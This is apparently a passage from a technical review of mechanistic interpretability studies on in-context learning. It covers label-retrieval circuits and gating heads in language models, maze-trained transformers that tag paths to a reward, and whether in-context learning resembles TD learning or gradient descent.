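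Gao and Gao removed the sixteen repeat detectors and added the gate direction to prompts without repeated labels. The margin rose by 0.58 nats, and one sharp reader's attention to the sink fell from 0.91 to 0.37. When they also removed the direction from the inputs of twenty readers, the gain fell to 0.43 nats, while removing a random direction made no difference. These readers therefore account for about a quarter of the gate's effect on the answer, and how the rest of the effect reaches the answer is unknown. The source of the signal is also only partly known, because removing all sixteen detectors eliminates only half of the difference between prompts with and without repeats.

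A theorem helps explain why the readers need a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which a network must output zero until a trigger token appears, and then the average of the tokens so far. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer softmax network can solve this task only by putting nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. A network can solve the task without a sink if it uses a form of attention whose weights can all be zero.

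The theorem explains the default but not why a repeated label is the trigger. The sink in Qwen is also less neutral than the one in the theorem. When Gao and Gao replaced the Qwen sink's value with one from a different prompt, the margin fell by 1.50 nats.

### Heads that oppose the latest label

The readers give more weight to recent examples, which on its own would bias the model toward the last label. Twenty-four "brake" heads counteract this by lowering that label's probability.

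Removing the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. But removing the brakes also made the answer lean towards the last label. The brakes therefore make the model less confident on average but also less sensitive to the order of the examples. Even in the intact model, shuffling the examples changed the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

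Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a bias towards recent labels does more damage in those prompts. It did not, so it is unclear what in training produces the brakes.

### Removing and replacing the readers

Removing twenty readers lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Gao and Gao chose the readers on one set of prompts and tested them on another, so the difference is unlikely to come from selecting heads that happened to matter on a few prompts. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats.

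A second experiment measured how much of an example's effect passes through these heads. When Gao and Gao changed the class of one example's sentence but kept its label, the margin fell by 1.80 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. When they kept the original prompt and patched in only the twenty readers' outputs from the changed prompt, the margin fell by 1.08 nats, so the twenty readers carry 60% of the effect.

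The model needs many readers partly because no single head directly adds more than about 0.2 nats to the answer. But the readers are not interchangeable. Removing seventeen of the twenty reduced performance by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reversed only about half of that reduction.

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough to produce the answer. At the final arrow, they kept 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with outputs from similar prompts. The margin was then 0.89 to 1.26 nats higher than in the intact model, depending on the kind of label. These heads can therefore produce the right answer, but they don't reproduce the whole model's behavior, because some of the replaced heads normally lower the margin. The test also left every earlier position intact, so it shows that the heads can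 read information from the label tokens but doesn't show whether they can put it there.

### What replicated in the other models

The separation between key and value appeared in all three models. On the rare-word prompts, twenty reader heads carried 45% of the effect of changing an example in Llama and slightly over 100% in SmolLM3. Llama also has brakes, which are heads that lower its margin, although none has much effect alone. Removing 24 together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 nats for removing random heads.

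The gate replicated less well. Adding the gate direction raised the margin in all three models, partly through the readers, but Llama still gave a label on 67% of the prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. Removing the repeat detectors weakened the gate signal in all three models, but Gao and Gao found the expected change in the answers only in Qwen. They suggest that these heads also carry other information in the other two models. Qwen also uses a pair of heads to encode the new sentence, while SmolLM3 and Llama spread this job over many heads.

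Earlier evidence for the lookup comes from tests of larger models with ordinary labels. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters on six sentence-classification datasets. They found the same sequence, in which the model encodes each text, merges the encoding into the label token, and then retrieves labels whose texts resemble the query.

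When Cho and colleagues blocked attention from the query to the labels in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points, while blocking the same number of random connections had almost no effect. Removing the examples lowered accuracy by 17.9 points. The examples must therefore also help in other ways, for instance by improving how the model encodes the query.

The meaning of the labels also affects the answer. When Gao and Gao used labels such as "animal" and "food", a little under half of the margin came from their meaning rather than from the examples, and this part did not pass through the readers. The retrieval account is therefore most complete for labels with no relevant meaning.

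### The same memory in a network trained from scratch

Gao and Gao also built the circuit by hand as a three-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks, and it reproduced the attention formula exactly. On prompts with repeated labels, removing its repeat detector raised the sink's share of attention from 0.02 to 0.54 and cut the margin from 0.83 to 0.39 nats. They then trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters to see whether it would develop the same parts.

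The vocabulary had 48 words, each belonging to two of eight hidden classes. A "sentence" was three words with exactly one class in common, and the labels changed with every prompt. The network had to find the shared class, work out which label went with it, and apply this to a new sentence. It learned to do this in all six training runs, with margins near 10 nats. Swapping the contents of a label token changed the answer by 7–11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer read those contents. This small network did not need many such heads, because a single head could change the answer enough.

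None of the six networks developed a gate. Three trained on a mix of prompts with and without repeated labels, and three trained only on prompts with repeated labels. In both cases the examples always gave the right answer, so there was never a reason to ignore them.

Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that looking up a label failed whenever no label repeated, and the correct answer was instead a random label that had not appeared in the examples. Four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and about 2 without. In two of the four, pushing the activations along the gate direction towards "no repeats" cut the margin from about 9 nats to about 1, a much larger drop than a random push caused.

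This data practically forces the network to detect repeats, because nothing else in the prompt indicates whether the examples will help. The experiment shows how a gate can arise, but not that ordinary text produced Qwen's gate for the same reason. The memory result is more general, because the memory appeared with all three kinds of training data. Like RL transformers, these networks trained across many small tasks, and they learned to look up the answer.

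### Retrieval and gradient descent

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, and that no step resembles fitting a rule or taking a gradient step. In gradient descent, a learner compares its prediction with the correct answer and uses the error to improve. In the circuit, the model attaches a class to each label and later looks that class up. Gao and Gao found no stage at which it compares a label with its own prediction and revises what the label token holds.

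The contrast is less sharp for a single gradient step. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, consider a linear model that predicts $Wx$ for an input $x$. If $W$ starts at zero, every prediction is zero, and the error on each example is just its label $y_i$. After one step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ examples, the prediction for a query $x_q$ is

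$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

This is a sum of the labels, each weighted by its input's similarity to the query. Apart from the softmax, the readers do the same. If "foo" is +1, "bar" is −1 and similarity depends only on class, the sum for a new complaint includes only the −1s, so the complaint gets the label "bar".

von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on linear regression and found that a single layer of linear attention learned weights that carry out this step. When inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network first learned to merge each pair into one token, much as the writer heads do, and then matched the performance of one gradient step.

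One step of gradient descent and a similarity-weighted lookup are therefore two descriptions of the same computation. A second step differs from a lookup because the error on each example then depends on the current prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper networks took several steps, using an improved form of gradient descent. The circuit in the language models shows no sign of a second step, which is evidence against repeated error correction but not against single-step gradient descent.

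The same is true of TD learning, whose first update from value estimates of zero is also just a lookup of immediate rewards.

### Why the circuit does not rule out TD learning elsewhere

The evidence covers a narrow task, mainly with two classes, short sentences, one-token labels and up to twelve examples. Gao and Gao found the same parts of the circuit in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and most of it still worked in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. But their prompts contained no rewards, and the model never made a decision that affected its next input.

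Such a task leaves no role for bootstrapping, the distinctive part of TD learning, because each example comes with its correct label and no later state has a value that could improve an earlier estimate. If we treat the label as a reward and the example as the end of an episode, the TD error is just $r-V(s)$, an ordinary prediction error.

A model may also solve different tasks in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of variants, each pair from the same task, across four tasks and three models. The circuit found on one variant also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. If circuits often fail to transfer between variants of one task, a circuit for labelling sentences is weak evidence about how a model navigates a grid.

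People and language models tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, an effect called structural priming. According to *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), Zhou and colleagues argue that this effect involves an implicit error-driven update in language models. If so, a structure should affect later sentences more when it is unexpected for the verb it appears with. This is a claim about behaviour and does not identify a circuit, but the labelling results do not contradict it.

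On tasks where rewards or later states mattered, Demircan and colleagues found TD-like features in Llama 3 70B, which is more than seventeen times the size of Qwen3-4B. The same model could look up labels in one prompt and update value estimates in another.

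## Stored intermediate results in a transformer trained to navigate mazes

Fang and Rajan trained two small transformers to find a hidden reward, one in open grids and one in branching mazes. These networks are the main evidence that an RL transformer can learn from rewards without standard value learning. Their context tokens start out as plain records of past steps, then take on information that the network computes from the rest of its history. The network reads this information when it chooses an action. The networks don't appear to choose actions by using values that rise towards the reward or by tracing a path to it.

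### The mazes and the training

Both networks have three layers and represent each token as a vector of 512 numbers. Each context token holds one step of exploration: a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The query token, which holds only the agent's current state, comes last. Lee and colleagues put it first in their decision-pretrained transformer, but Fang and Rajan wanted the context tokens to work like memories that exist before the agent needs them. Since tokens can't attend to later tokens, nothing in a context token can depend on the query.

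The history comes from a random walk, and the training target is the optimal action in the query state. No part of the loss involves values.

The grids have 25 squares and no walls. The reward square and the ten random numbers that represent each square change from task to task, so the network can't recognise a square from an earlier task. But neighbouring squares get similar numbers, which gives the network some information about the layout.

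The branching mazes are binary trees with seven levels and up to 127 states, and the reward is always at a leaf. The agent can move to the left child, right child or parent, or stay where it is. Training used trees with some branches missing, and testing used the complete tree. For each kind of maze, Fang and Rajan trained five networks from different random initialisations and analysed the one that did best, so each of their proposed algorithms describes a single network.

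### Learning faster than Q-learning

In new grids, the network earned close to the maximum return after finding the reward once. When the history contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took the shortest route in more than 60% of tests, often through squares it had never visited. Random choices would have produced the shortest route 2% of the time.

Fang and Rajan trained two Q-learning programs on the same histories, replaying the steps until the value estimates settled. One program stored its values in a table, which kept the states distinct, and the other used a neural network. Both earned less than the transformer after the same number of rewards.

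This doesn't show that the transformer works without values, because it had been trained on many similar mazes and the Q-learners had not. One benefit of that training appeared in the trees when the agent started from states it had visited only after the last reward. With 800 steps of history, the table-based learner did worse than the transformer from those states, but matched it from states visited before a reward.

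If the agent finds the reward, moves up to the parent and then goes down the other branch, its history contains steps away from the reward but none back towards it. Q-learning therefore has no recorded route along which to pass the reward's value. The transformer has learned that moving to the parent undoes a move to a child. A value learner given this rule could add the reversed steps to its history to overcome this limitation, so comparing the transformer with Q-learning can't establish whether the transformer computes values.

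### Values and straight-line distance

To look for values inside the networks, Fang and Rajan trained linear probes on the query token. If the only reward is 1 at the goal and the agent takes the shortest route, the value of a state depends only on $d$, the number of steps to the goal:

$$V^*(s)=\gamma^{\,d(s,\,\mathrm{goal})}$$

In the grids, the probes predicted this value accurately, with an error of about 0.04 in the last layer at a discount of 0.8. But a probe could also predict it fairly well from a network that represents only the positions of the agent and the goal, because squares near the goal have high values. Fang and Rajan therefore trained probes on a second quantity, which uses the same formula with straight-line distance instead of steps.

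The two quantities differ for squares that are in neither the goal's row nor its column. A square four to the left of the goal is four steps away, and so is a square three to the left and one below. Both have a value of 0.8⁴ = 0.41. But the second square is only 3.16 squares away in a straight line, which gives 0.8^3.16 = 0.49.

The probes predicted the straight-line version more accurately. Since the agent can't move diagonally, Fang and Rajan conclude that the network represents the geometry of the grid and that the apparent values are a by-product.

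At a discount of 0.8, the straight-line quantity ranges from 0.28 to 1 across the grid, while the true value ranges from 0.17 to 1. This weakens the comparison, because a probe could have a smaller average error on the straight-line quantity without tracking it any better. An agent in an open grid could also reach the goal by always moving to the neighbouring square with the shortest straight-line distance to the goal. So the result is evidence that the network doesn't represent discounted reward, but the quantity it does represent could still guide its actions.

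The probes did worse in the trees. They fitted the values well with a discount of 0.4, but those values fall to 0.06 three steps from the reward and are close to zero farther away. The probes explained at most 53% of the variance with a discount of 0.8, which gives distant states clearly different values. Fang and Rajan conclude that the decoded values are reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, while an agent may start as many as 12 steps away.

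This is fairly good evidence that the network does not compare values along the whole route. It is weaker evidence against value learning in general, because a linear probe can miss values stored in a more complicated form. The value results also come from the query token, while a network that runs TD exactly can keep its estimates in the context tokens.

The short range also roughly matches what TD learning would produce in a three-layer network that performs one update per layer. The network may therefore do something like TD learning close to the reward, but this could not explain how it chooses correctly at the top of the tree, six steps from the reward.

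### Testing for a planned path

An agent could also do without stored values by planning a route from its current state to the goal before it moves. To plan when it chooses an action, the network would have to retrieve the states in between. Fang and Rajan tested for this in two ways.

The researchers first measured how strongly the network's output for the best action depended on each context token. They used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to an input as that input changes gradually from a baseline to its real value. The baseline was the same history with the actions removed. In both kinds of maze, tokens near the current state and near the goal strongly influenced the output, while tokens in the middle of the route had little or no influence. A six-layer network trained on trees showed the same pattern.

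They then blocked attention from the query token to every context token containing a particular state, one layer at a time. Blocking the states in the middle of the route did not make the network's choices worse. Together with the first test, this is good evidence that the query token does not step through the route when the network chooses.

However, the tests did not block attention between context tokens, so the network could have worked out routes to the goal before it reached the query. Each test also blocked only one state in one layer, and neighbouring tokens may have held the same information. The conclusion therefore applies only to the moment of choice, and in both algorithms that Fang and Rajan propose, much of the computation happens earlier.

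### An angle to the goal in the grids

In the grids, they propose that the network works in three steps:

1. It joins neighbouring steps of the history into a map of the grid.
2. It computes the angle from the current square to the goal.
3. It chooses an action that goes in that direction.

The query token's vectors for different squares have no clear order with one step of history, but with 250 steps they form a map that resembles the grid. By then, the same square also has similar vectors in different tasks, even though its input numbers are different. By the second layer, a probe could read the agent's position with a combined horizontal and vertical error of less than one square. The map hardly changed when Fang and Rajan removed the rewards from the history, so it does not depend on value.

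Attention patterns suggest that the network builds the map by first joining neighbouring steps and then combining the pieces. In the first layer, context tokens attend mostly to steps that took place nearby, and in the second they attend more widely. No intervention tested this explanation.

If the agent is at $(x_q, y_q)$ and the goal is at $(x_g, y_g)$, the angle is

$$\theta=\operatorname{atan2}(y_g-y_q,\;x_g-x_q)$$

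For an agent at (1, 1) and a goal at (4, 2), the angle from the agent to the goal is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the agent should move right. Probes could decode the angle accurately by the second layer. Blocking the query token's attention in the second layer to tokens near the current square or the goal made the network's choices worse, but doing so in the first or third layer did not. We would expect this if the second layer compares the two positions.

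The last step has the least support. The shortcuts are consistent with it, because an agent can use the direction of the goal to cross squares it has never visited. But Fang and Rajan did not change the decoded angle to see whether the action changed.

The context tokens also contain angles to the goal, but the network can't depend entirely on these. A token from before the first reward can't contain the goal's direction, because it can't attend to later tokens. Yet the network performed equally well from squares it had visited only before any reward and from those it had visited only afterwards. For squares visited only before any reward, the query token must combine a stored position with information about the goal.

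An angle is enough only because the grids have no walls. In a grid with obstacles, the best first move may lead away from the goal, so a network that represents true action values should differ from one that represents only geometry. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested this in language models acting as agents in 5-by-5 grids with obstacles. They trained linear probes to predict the length of the shortest known route after each possible move. The probes still ranked the moves correctly where the agent had to take a detour and a simple distance rule was misleading.

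In 58% of the states tested, the probe identified the best move while Qwen2.5-7B chose a worse one. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figure was 34%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. The probe may have learned to combine facts about the map into an answer that the model never computed. The angle in Fang and Rajan's network could have the same problem.

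### Tags on the path to the reward

In the tree mazes, moving to the parent is the right action in almost every state, because the agent usually has to go up before it can go down the correct branch. Only six of the 127 states, those on the path from the root to the rewarded leaf, require a move to the left or right child. The network learned this default. When Fang and Rajan removed the rewards from its history, it tended to move to the parent from every state except the root.

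The network therefore has to find out whether its current state is one of the six and, if so, which child to choose. Fang and Rajan propose that it does so as follows:

1. The context tokens exchange information, and those for steps on the path to the reward acquire a tag.
2. The query token looks for tagged tokens that contain the current state. If there are none, the network moves to the parent.
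3. If there are some, the network reads the correct action from them.

Suppose the agent is at state B, which is on the path. Its right child, C, leads to the reward, and its left child, D, does not. The history may contain any of these steps:

| Step in the history | On the path? | Action it suggests at B |
|---|---|---|
| B to C, by moving right | yes | right |
| C to B, by moving to the parent | yes | right, by reversing the step |
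| B to D, by moving left | no | left |
| D to B, by moving to the parent | no | left, by reversing the step |

The network needs the tags to tell which of these steps to follow. It can then use a step in either direction, as long as it can work out which action reverses a move to the parent. Probes of the context tokens entering the last layer recovered both whether a step is on the path and which action would reverse it.

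Fang and Rajan restricted the query token in the last layer to attend only to tokens containing the current state, and the output did not change. It also did not change when they allowed only tokens for steps on the path, whether towards the reward or away from it. The network did worse when they allowed only tokens that contained the current state but were off the path. So when it chooses an action, this network retrieves an answer from its context, much as the language models that Gao and Gao studied retrieve labels.

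The step into B from its parent is also on the path, but it doesn't show which way to leave B. Fang and Rajan do not explain how the network avoids being misled by such steps.

The evidence that the network creates tags by joining steps backwards from the reward comes only from decoding. Across layers, the probe's accuracy improved first for steps close to the reward and very far from it, then for steps in between. The far steps may be easy to classify because no state more than six steps from the reward can be on the path. Attention between context tokens was also more local in the first layer than in the second, as in the grids.

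A step from before the first reward can never have a tag, because its token can't attend to a reward that comes later. This matters less in a tree, where the only way out of the rewarded leaf is up through the states on the path, so an agent that keeps exploring creates new tokens for at least some of them. Still, the same steps in a different order can leave the network with different tags.

Other networks trained on optimal actions are also sensitive to order. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied decision-pretrained transformers on bandits, where the order of past pulls should not matter to an ideal Bayesian learner. Rearranging the history, or changing it in other ways that preserved the evidence, systematically changed the networks' action probabilities, even when the networks earned about as much as a Bayesian method. The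 theory that such networks perform posterior sampling in ideal conditions is therefore a poor guide to the computation they learn in training.

The closest parallel to the tree algorithm is in a transformer trained without rewards to find paths through trees. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found that it works backwards from the goal one node at a time. It also works backwards from several other nodes at once and stores the resulting pieces of path in "register tokens", which serve as working memory. To test whether the network used these tokens, they replaced their contents with those from other inputs. This made no difference for paths of up to four steps and very little for paths of five, as expected if the last token can trace short paths on its own.

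### Whether the tags are a kind of value

Fang and Rajan describe the tags as spreading outwards from the reward, as value estimates do in TD learning. The network may therefore learn values, but in a form that the probes for discounted value were not designed to find.

The two are closely related mathematically. Let $T(s)$ be 1 if a state is on the path to the reward and 0 if it isn't. The rewarded leaf has a tag of 1 and every other leaf has a tag of 0. For all other states,

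$$T(s)=\max_{c\,\in\,\mathrm{children}(s)}T(c)$$

The optimal value of a state with no immediate reward follows almost the same rule:

$$V^*(s)=\gamma\max_{s'}V^*(s')$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that the agent can reach in one move. The rules match if the discount is 1 and the agent can only move down. A tag is therefore the value of a state in a simpler problem, in which the agent can never go back up and doesn't care how long it takes to reach the reward.

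The decoding results don't rule out that the network computes the tags with a form of value backup, but it could not back up only one step per layer. The path is six steps long, and only two layers can create the tags, because the tags are already present when the context tokens enter the last layer. The network must either pass information over several steps at once or identify the path in some other way.

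The transformer might compare states directly. In the trees, as in the grids, states that are close together have similar input numbers. A context token could attend to the reward and use this similarity to estimate how near the reward is, without passing anything from state to state. Fang and Rajan repeated some of their analyses with unrelated input numbers and found broadly similar representations, but these analyses did not include the search for tags.

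TD learning also needs a TD error, and Fang and Rajan report no signal like one. The tags would not be enough in a maze with a small reward in one branch and a large one in another, because both paths would have tags and the network would need something like a value to choose between them. The mazes in these experiments never required that choice.

### Whether a different loss would have produced values

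The training may also explain the lack of value representations. Fang and Rajan trained their networks on the optimal action for every query, so the networks never had to learn from rewards which actions were best. A reinforcement-learning loss more strongly encourages a network to represent values, and many such losses require it to output them. Liang and Lai likewise found TD-style updates in networks they had trained to reproduce those updates.

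Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, describe a loss that would allow a direct test of whether the original loss explains the maze network's tags. They still give the transformer the history as input, but train it to output a value for each action. The target is the reward plus the network's own highest value estimate for the next state. A probe near the output of such a network would almost certainly find values, but this would not show how the network computes them from a new history. Lin and colleagues stress that they do not claim that its attention layers perform value updates. But if the maze network were trained this way and had the same tags in its context tokens, the original loss could not be the reason for them.

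Some evidence already suggests that a reinforcement-learning loss does not guarantee learning by value updates. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, studied a recurrent RL-squared agent that outputs both actions and values. They also trained a second agent, erasing its memory between episodes but telling it, after the first episode, which task it was in. This agent could not learn from earlier episodes, yet its learning curves and final behaviour resembled those of the original. They conclude that the information the original agent carries between episodes is a belief about which task it faces. The agent may therefore change its value output because it recognises the task, without correcting an old estimate.

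Reinforcement learning can also produce planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Probes of each square's activations could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

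Bush and colleagues then changed these predictions to make the agent push a box along a longer route than it otherwise would. This worked in 56–81% of tests, depending on the layer, compared with 4–32% for random changes of similar size. Probes could also read where the agent itself would walk, and changing those predictions made it walk a longer route in 90–99% of tests, compared with about 30% for random changes. This is stronger causal evidence than there is for the angle in the grids. However, the Sokoban agent sees the whole puzzle and does not have to learn a new task from past rewards, so its plans do not show how a meta-trained agent learns.

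In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) studied a meta-trained agent that plans. But they built in its ability to imagine sequences of actions, and training only taught it when to use this ability.

Training on actions alone can also teach a transformer more than which action to take next. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict goal-directed behaviour in a grid, and reports that probes could read the current subgoal from its activations, although the training data never labelled the subgoals.

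The most useful comparison is *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, in which Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) also trained networks to produce optimal actions. Their networks were recurrent and received the rewards as input instead of discovering them. In the hardest task, every location had a different reward at every moment, so the agent had to be in the right place at the right time. Networks trained on this task represented their whole future route at once, with a separate group of activity for each future step. The connections between these groups closely matched the layout of the environment. When the researchers strongly stimulated the activity representing a single location on an alternative route, the network switched to representing that entire route.

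Networks trained with the same kind of loss to reach a single fixed goal did not reliably learn such plans. Jensen and colleagues found that simpler solutions were enough for this task and used less activity. Fang and Rajan's mazes also have one reward that never moves, so the task's simplicity may explain the absence of planning at least as well as the loss does.

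## The view that training decides the mechanism

A transformer's architecture does not determine which algorithm it runs. The network that Wang and colleagues trained could have run either residual gradient or TD learning, and it learned TD only when the tasks were varied enough. If training selects the algorithm, there is no particular reason to expect two transformers with different training to run the same one.

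RL transformers and language models differ in almost everything that could affect which mechanism training produces. A typical RL transformer trains on thousands of small tasks of the same form, its history is nearly always relevant, and the correct output is a value or an action. A language model trains on text, most of which contains no task, and the next word often depends on facts that the model can store in its weights. On this view, finding TD learning in a value-prediction network provides little evidence about the mechanisms in Llama.

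Researchers have already argued that a mechanism found in small transformers, gradient descent, also explains in-context learning in language models. This is the closest precedent for the present dispute over TD learning, and the strongest version of the claim held up poorly.

### Small transformers and linear regression

In linear regression, the learner estimates a hidden weight vector $w$ from examples that pair an input $x$ with the answer $w \cdot x$. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of 40 examples, with a new random $w$ for each sequence. They compared the networks' predictions with those of standard algorithms given the same examples.

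With eight-dimensional inputs, a 16-layer transformer's predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares, which finds the $w$ with the smallest total squared error. Predictions from a single gradient step or an average over the nearest examples matched the transformer's much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many vectors $w$ fit the data exactly, and the transformer's predictions matched those of the shortest one.

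When the answers contained noise, the best match was ridge regression, which also penalises large weights:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ lists the answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The $\lambda$ that best described the transformer was always the one that gives the lowest expected error for the amount of noise in the data. Training had therefore fitted the algorithm to its statistics.

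Depth also affected which algorithm the transformers resembled. On noiseless data, one-layer transformers came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. All of these networks were trained with the same loss and the same kind of data, so training alone does not decide the algorithm, and the size of the network limits which algorithms training can produce.

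Most of this evidence is behavioural, but probes also recovered two quantities that a regression algorithm would compute. In a network trained on four-dimensional problems, the probes could decode $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12.

von Oswald and colleagues had more direct evidence, since the trained weights of their one-layer linear network matched weights that perform one gradient step. A network with weights interpolated between the trained and the hand-built ones had the same loss as both, even on inputs with a different scale from the training data. They hypothesised that language models learn in context by similar means, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

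Larger regression networks may not have learned a general algorithm. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* tested such networks on prompts from outside the training distribution, where a network running least squares would still work, and found that they failed to generalise.

### The claim that language models fine-tune themselves

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a much bolder claim, that ordinary GPT models in effect fine-tune their own weights as they read examples. Their argument starts from an identity. Gradient descent changes a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ by adding, for each training example, the product of an error signal $e_i$ and the input $x'_i$. The output of the trained layer for a new input $x$ is then

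$$F(x)=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x'_i\cdot x)$$

The sum has the form of linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues applied this identity in reverse. Without the softmax, attention to the examples in a prompt adds a sum of this form to the output, so they interpreted the examples' value vectors as gradients and the sum as a temporary change to the model's weights.

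The identity holds for any attention weights, including random ones, so it cannot show that a model has learned to do anything. In gradient descent, the error signal depends on the difference between a prediction and the correct answer, but the algebra does not require a value vector to depend on such a difference.

Dai and colleagues therefore also compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning, in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On six text-classification datasets, they either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, one at a time and in the same order. In-context learning gave the right answer for 86% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. The two procedures also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.186 and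 0.225 in the two models, compared with about zero for random changes.

The overlap in corrected queries is weak evidence because in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. In-context learning must therefore have corrected at least three quarters of the model's original errors, so it was likely to correct most of the few that fine-tuning corrected.

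### Tests on pretrained language models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the smaller model and added a control, a network with random weights. This network cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows to fine-tuning must have another cause. Changes in attention outputs had an average similarity to fine-tuning of 0.09 over five datasets in both the trained and untrained networks.

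The original measure also inflated the scores. It rescaled every attention output to the same length before calculating the changes, and Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes can then have a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the trained network's average score over all six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Some of the evidence remains after their control. On a corrected measure of changes in attention weights, the trained network averaged 0.22 over the five datasets and the untrained one averaged 0.15, although most of that gap comes from a single dataset.

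Deutch and colleagues also object that each layer in a forward pass can use only the output of earlier layers, while fine-tuning changes each layer using an error passed back through all the later ones. They tried a variant of fine-tuning in which every layer predicts the next word and learns only from its own error. Similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the variant did better just because its gradients were larger.

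Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to applying conclusions about regression networks to language models. The regression experiments show that training only on regression problems can produce weights that run gradient descent, but not that training on text produces such weights.

One of their arguments is that the hand-built weights look nothing like those of a real model. The construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA-7B's key and query matrices to be zero, but far fewer are even close to zero. This is not a strong objection, because a model that represented its inputs along different directions could spread the same computation over many entries.

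Shen and colleagues' argument from the order of the examples is better. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but language models' answers depend heavily on the order of the examples in the prompt. Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned on one example at a time, which makes order matter. But Shen and colleagues had also tested optimisers for which order matters, and LLaMA-7B was still much more sensitive to order when the examples were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. This rules out the standard versions of gradient descent, though one that gave recent examples more weight could still fit.

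Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from each of four datasets. They compared its ten most likely next tokens after fine-tuning with its ten most likely when the same examples were in the prompt instead. These lists overlapped less than lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news-classification task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

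The comparison has two limits. Fine-tuning for 200 passes over eight examples is likely to overfit, so gradient descent may have performed worse than it could have. Shen and colleagues also updated either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, and could not search every part of the network for a smaller model that in-context learning might update. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

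These tests leave open the weaker claim that language models run gradient descent on a small linear model that exists only in their activations, as the regression networks do. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model's own weights, and Deutch and colleagues stress that their results count only against updates to those weights.

Some papers still defend the gradient-descent account. *In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm* proves that one linearised attention layer is equivalent to one gradient step on a specific dataset. It also argues that a language model with many layers behaves as if each layer were trained in turn, which would avoid the problem of passing errors backwards. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may classify by kernel gradient descent, in which each example affects the prediction according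 to its similarity to the query.

*Context Collapse* (2026) still lists gradient descent among the main theories of in-context learning, but the experiments it describes used transformers trained on regression. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced in language models shows no sign of a second gradient step.

*Learning without training* (2025) contrasts the gradient-descent hypothesis with evidence that language models often do nearly as well when the examples in the prompt have random labels as when they have correct ones. A model that fitted the random labels would do badly. In such tasks, the examples probably help the model find an ability it already has, a strategy that pretraining on text would encourage.

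### How the training tasks select a strategy

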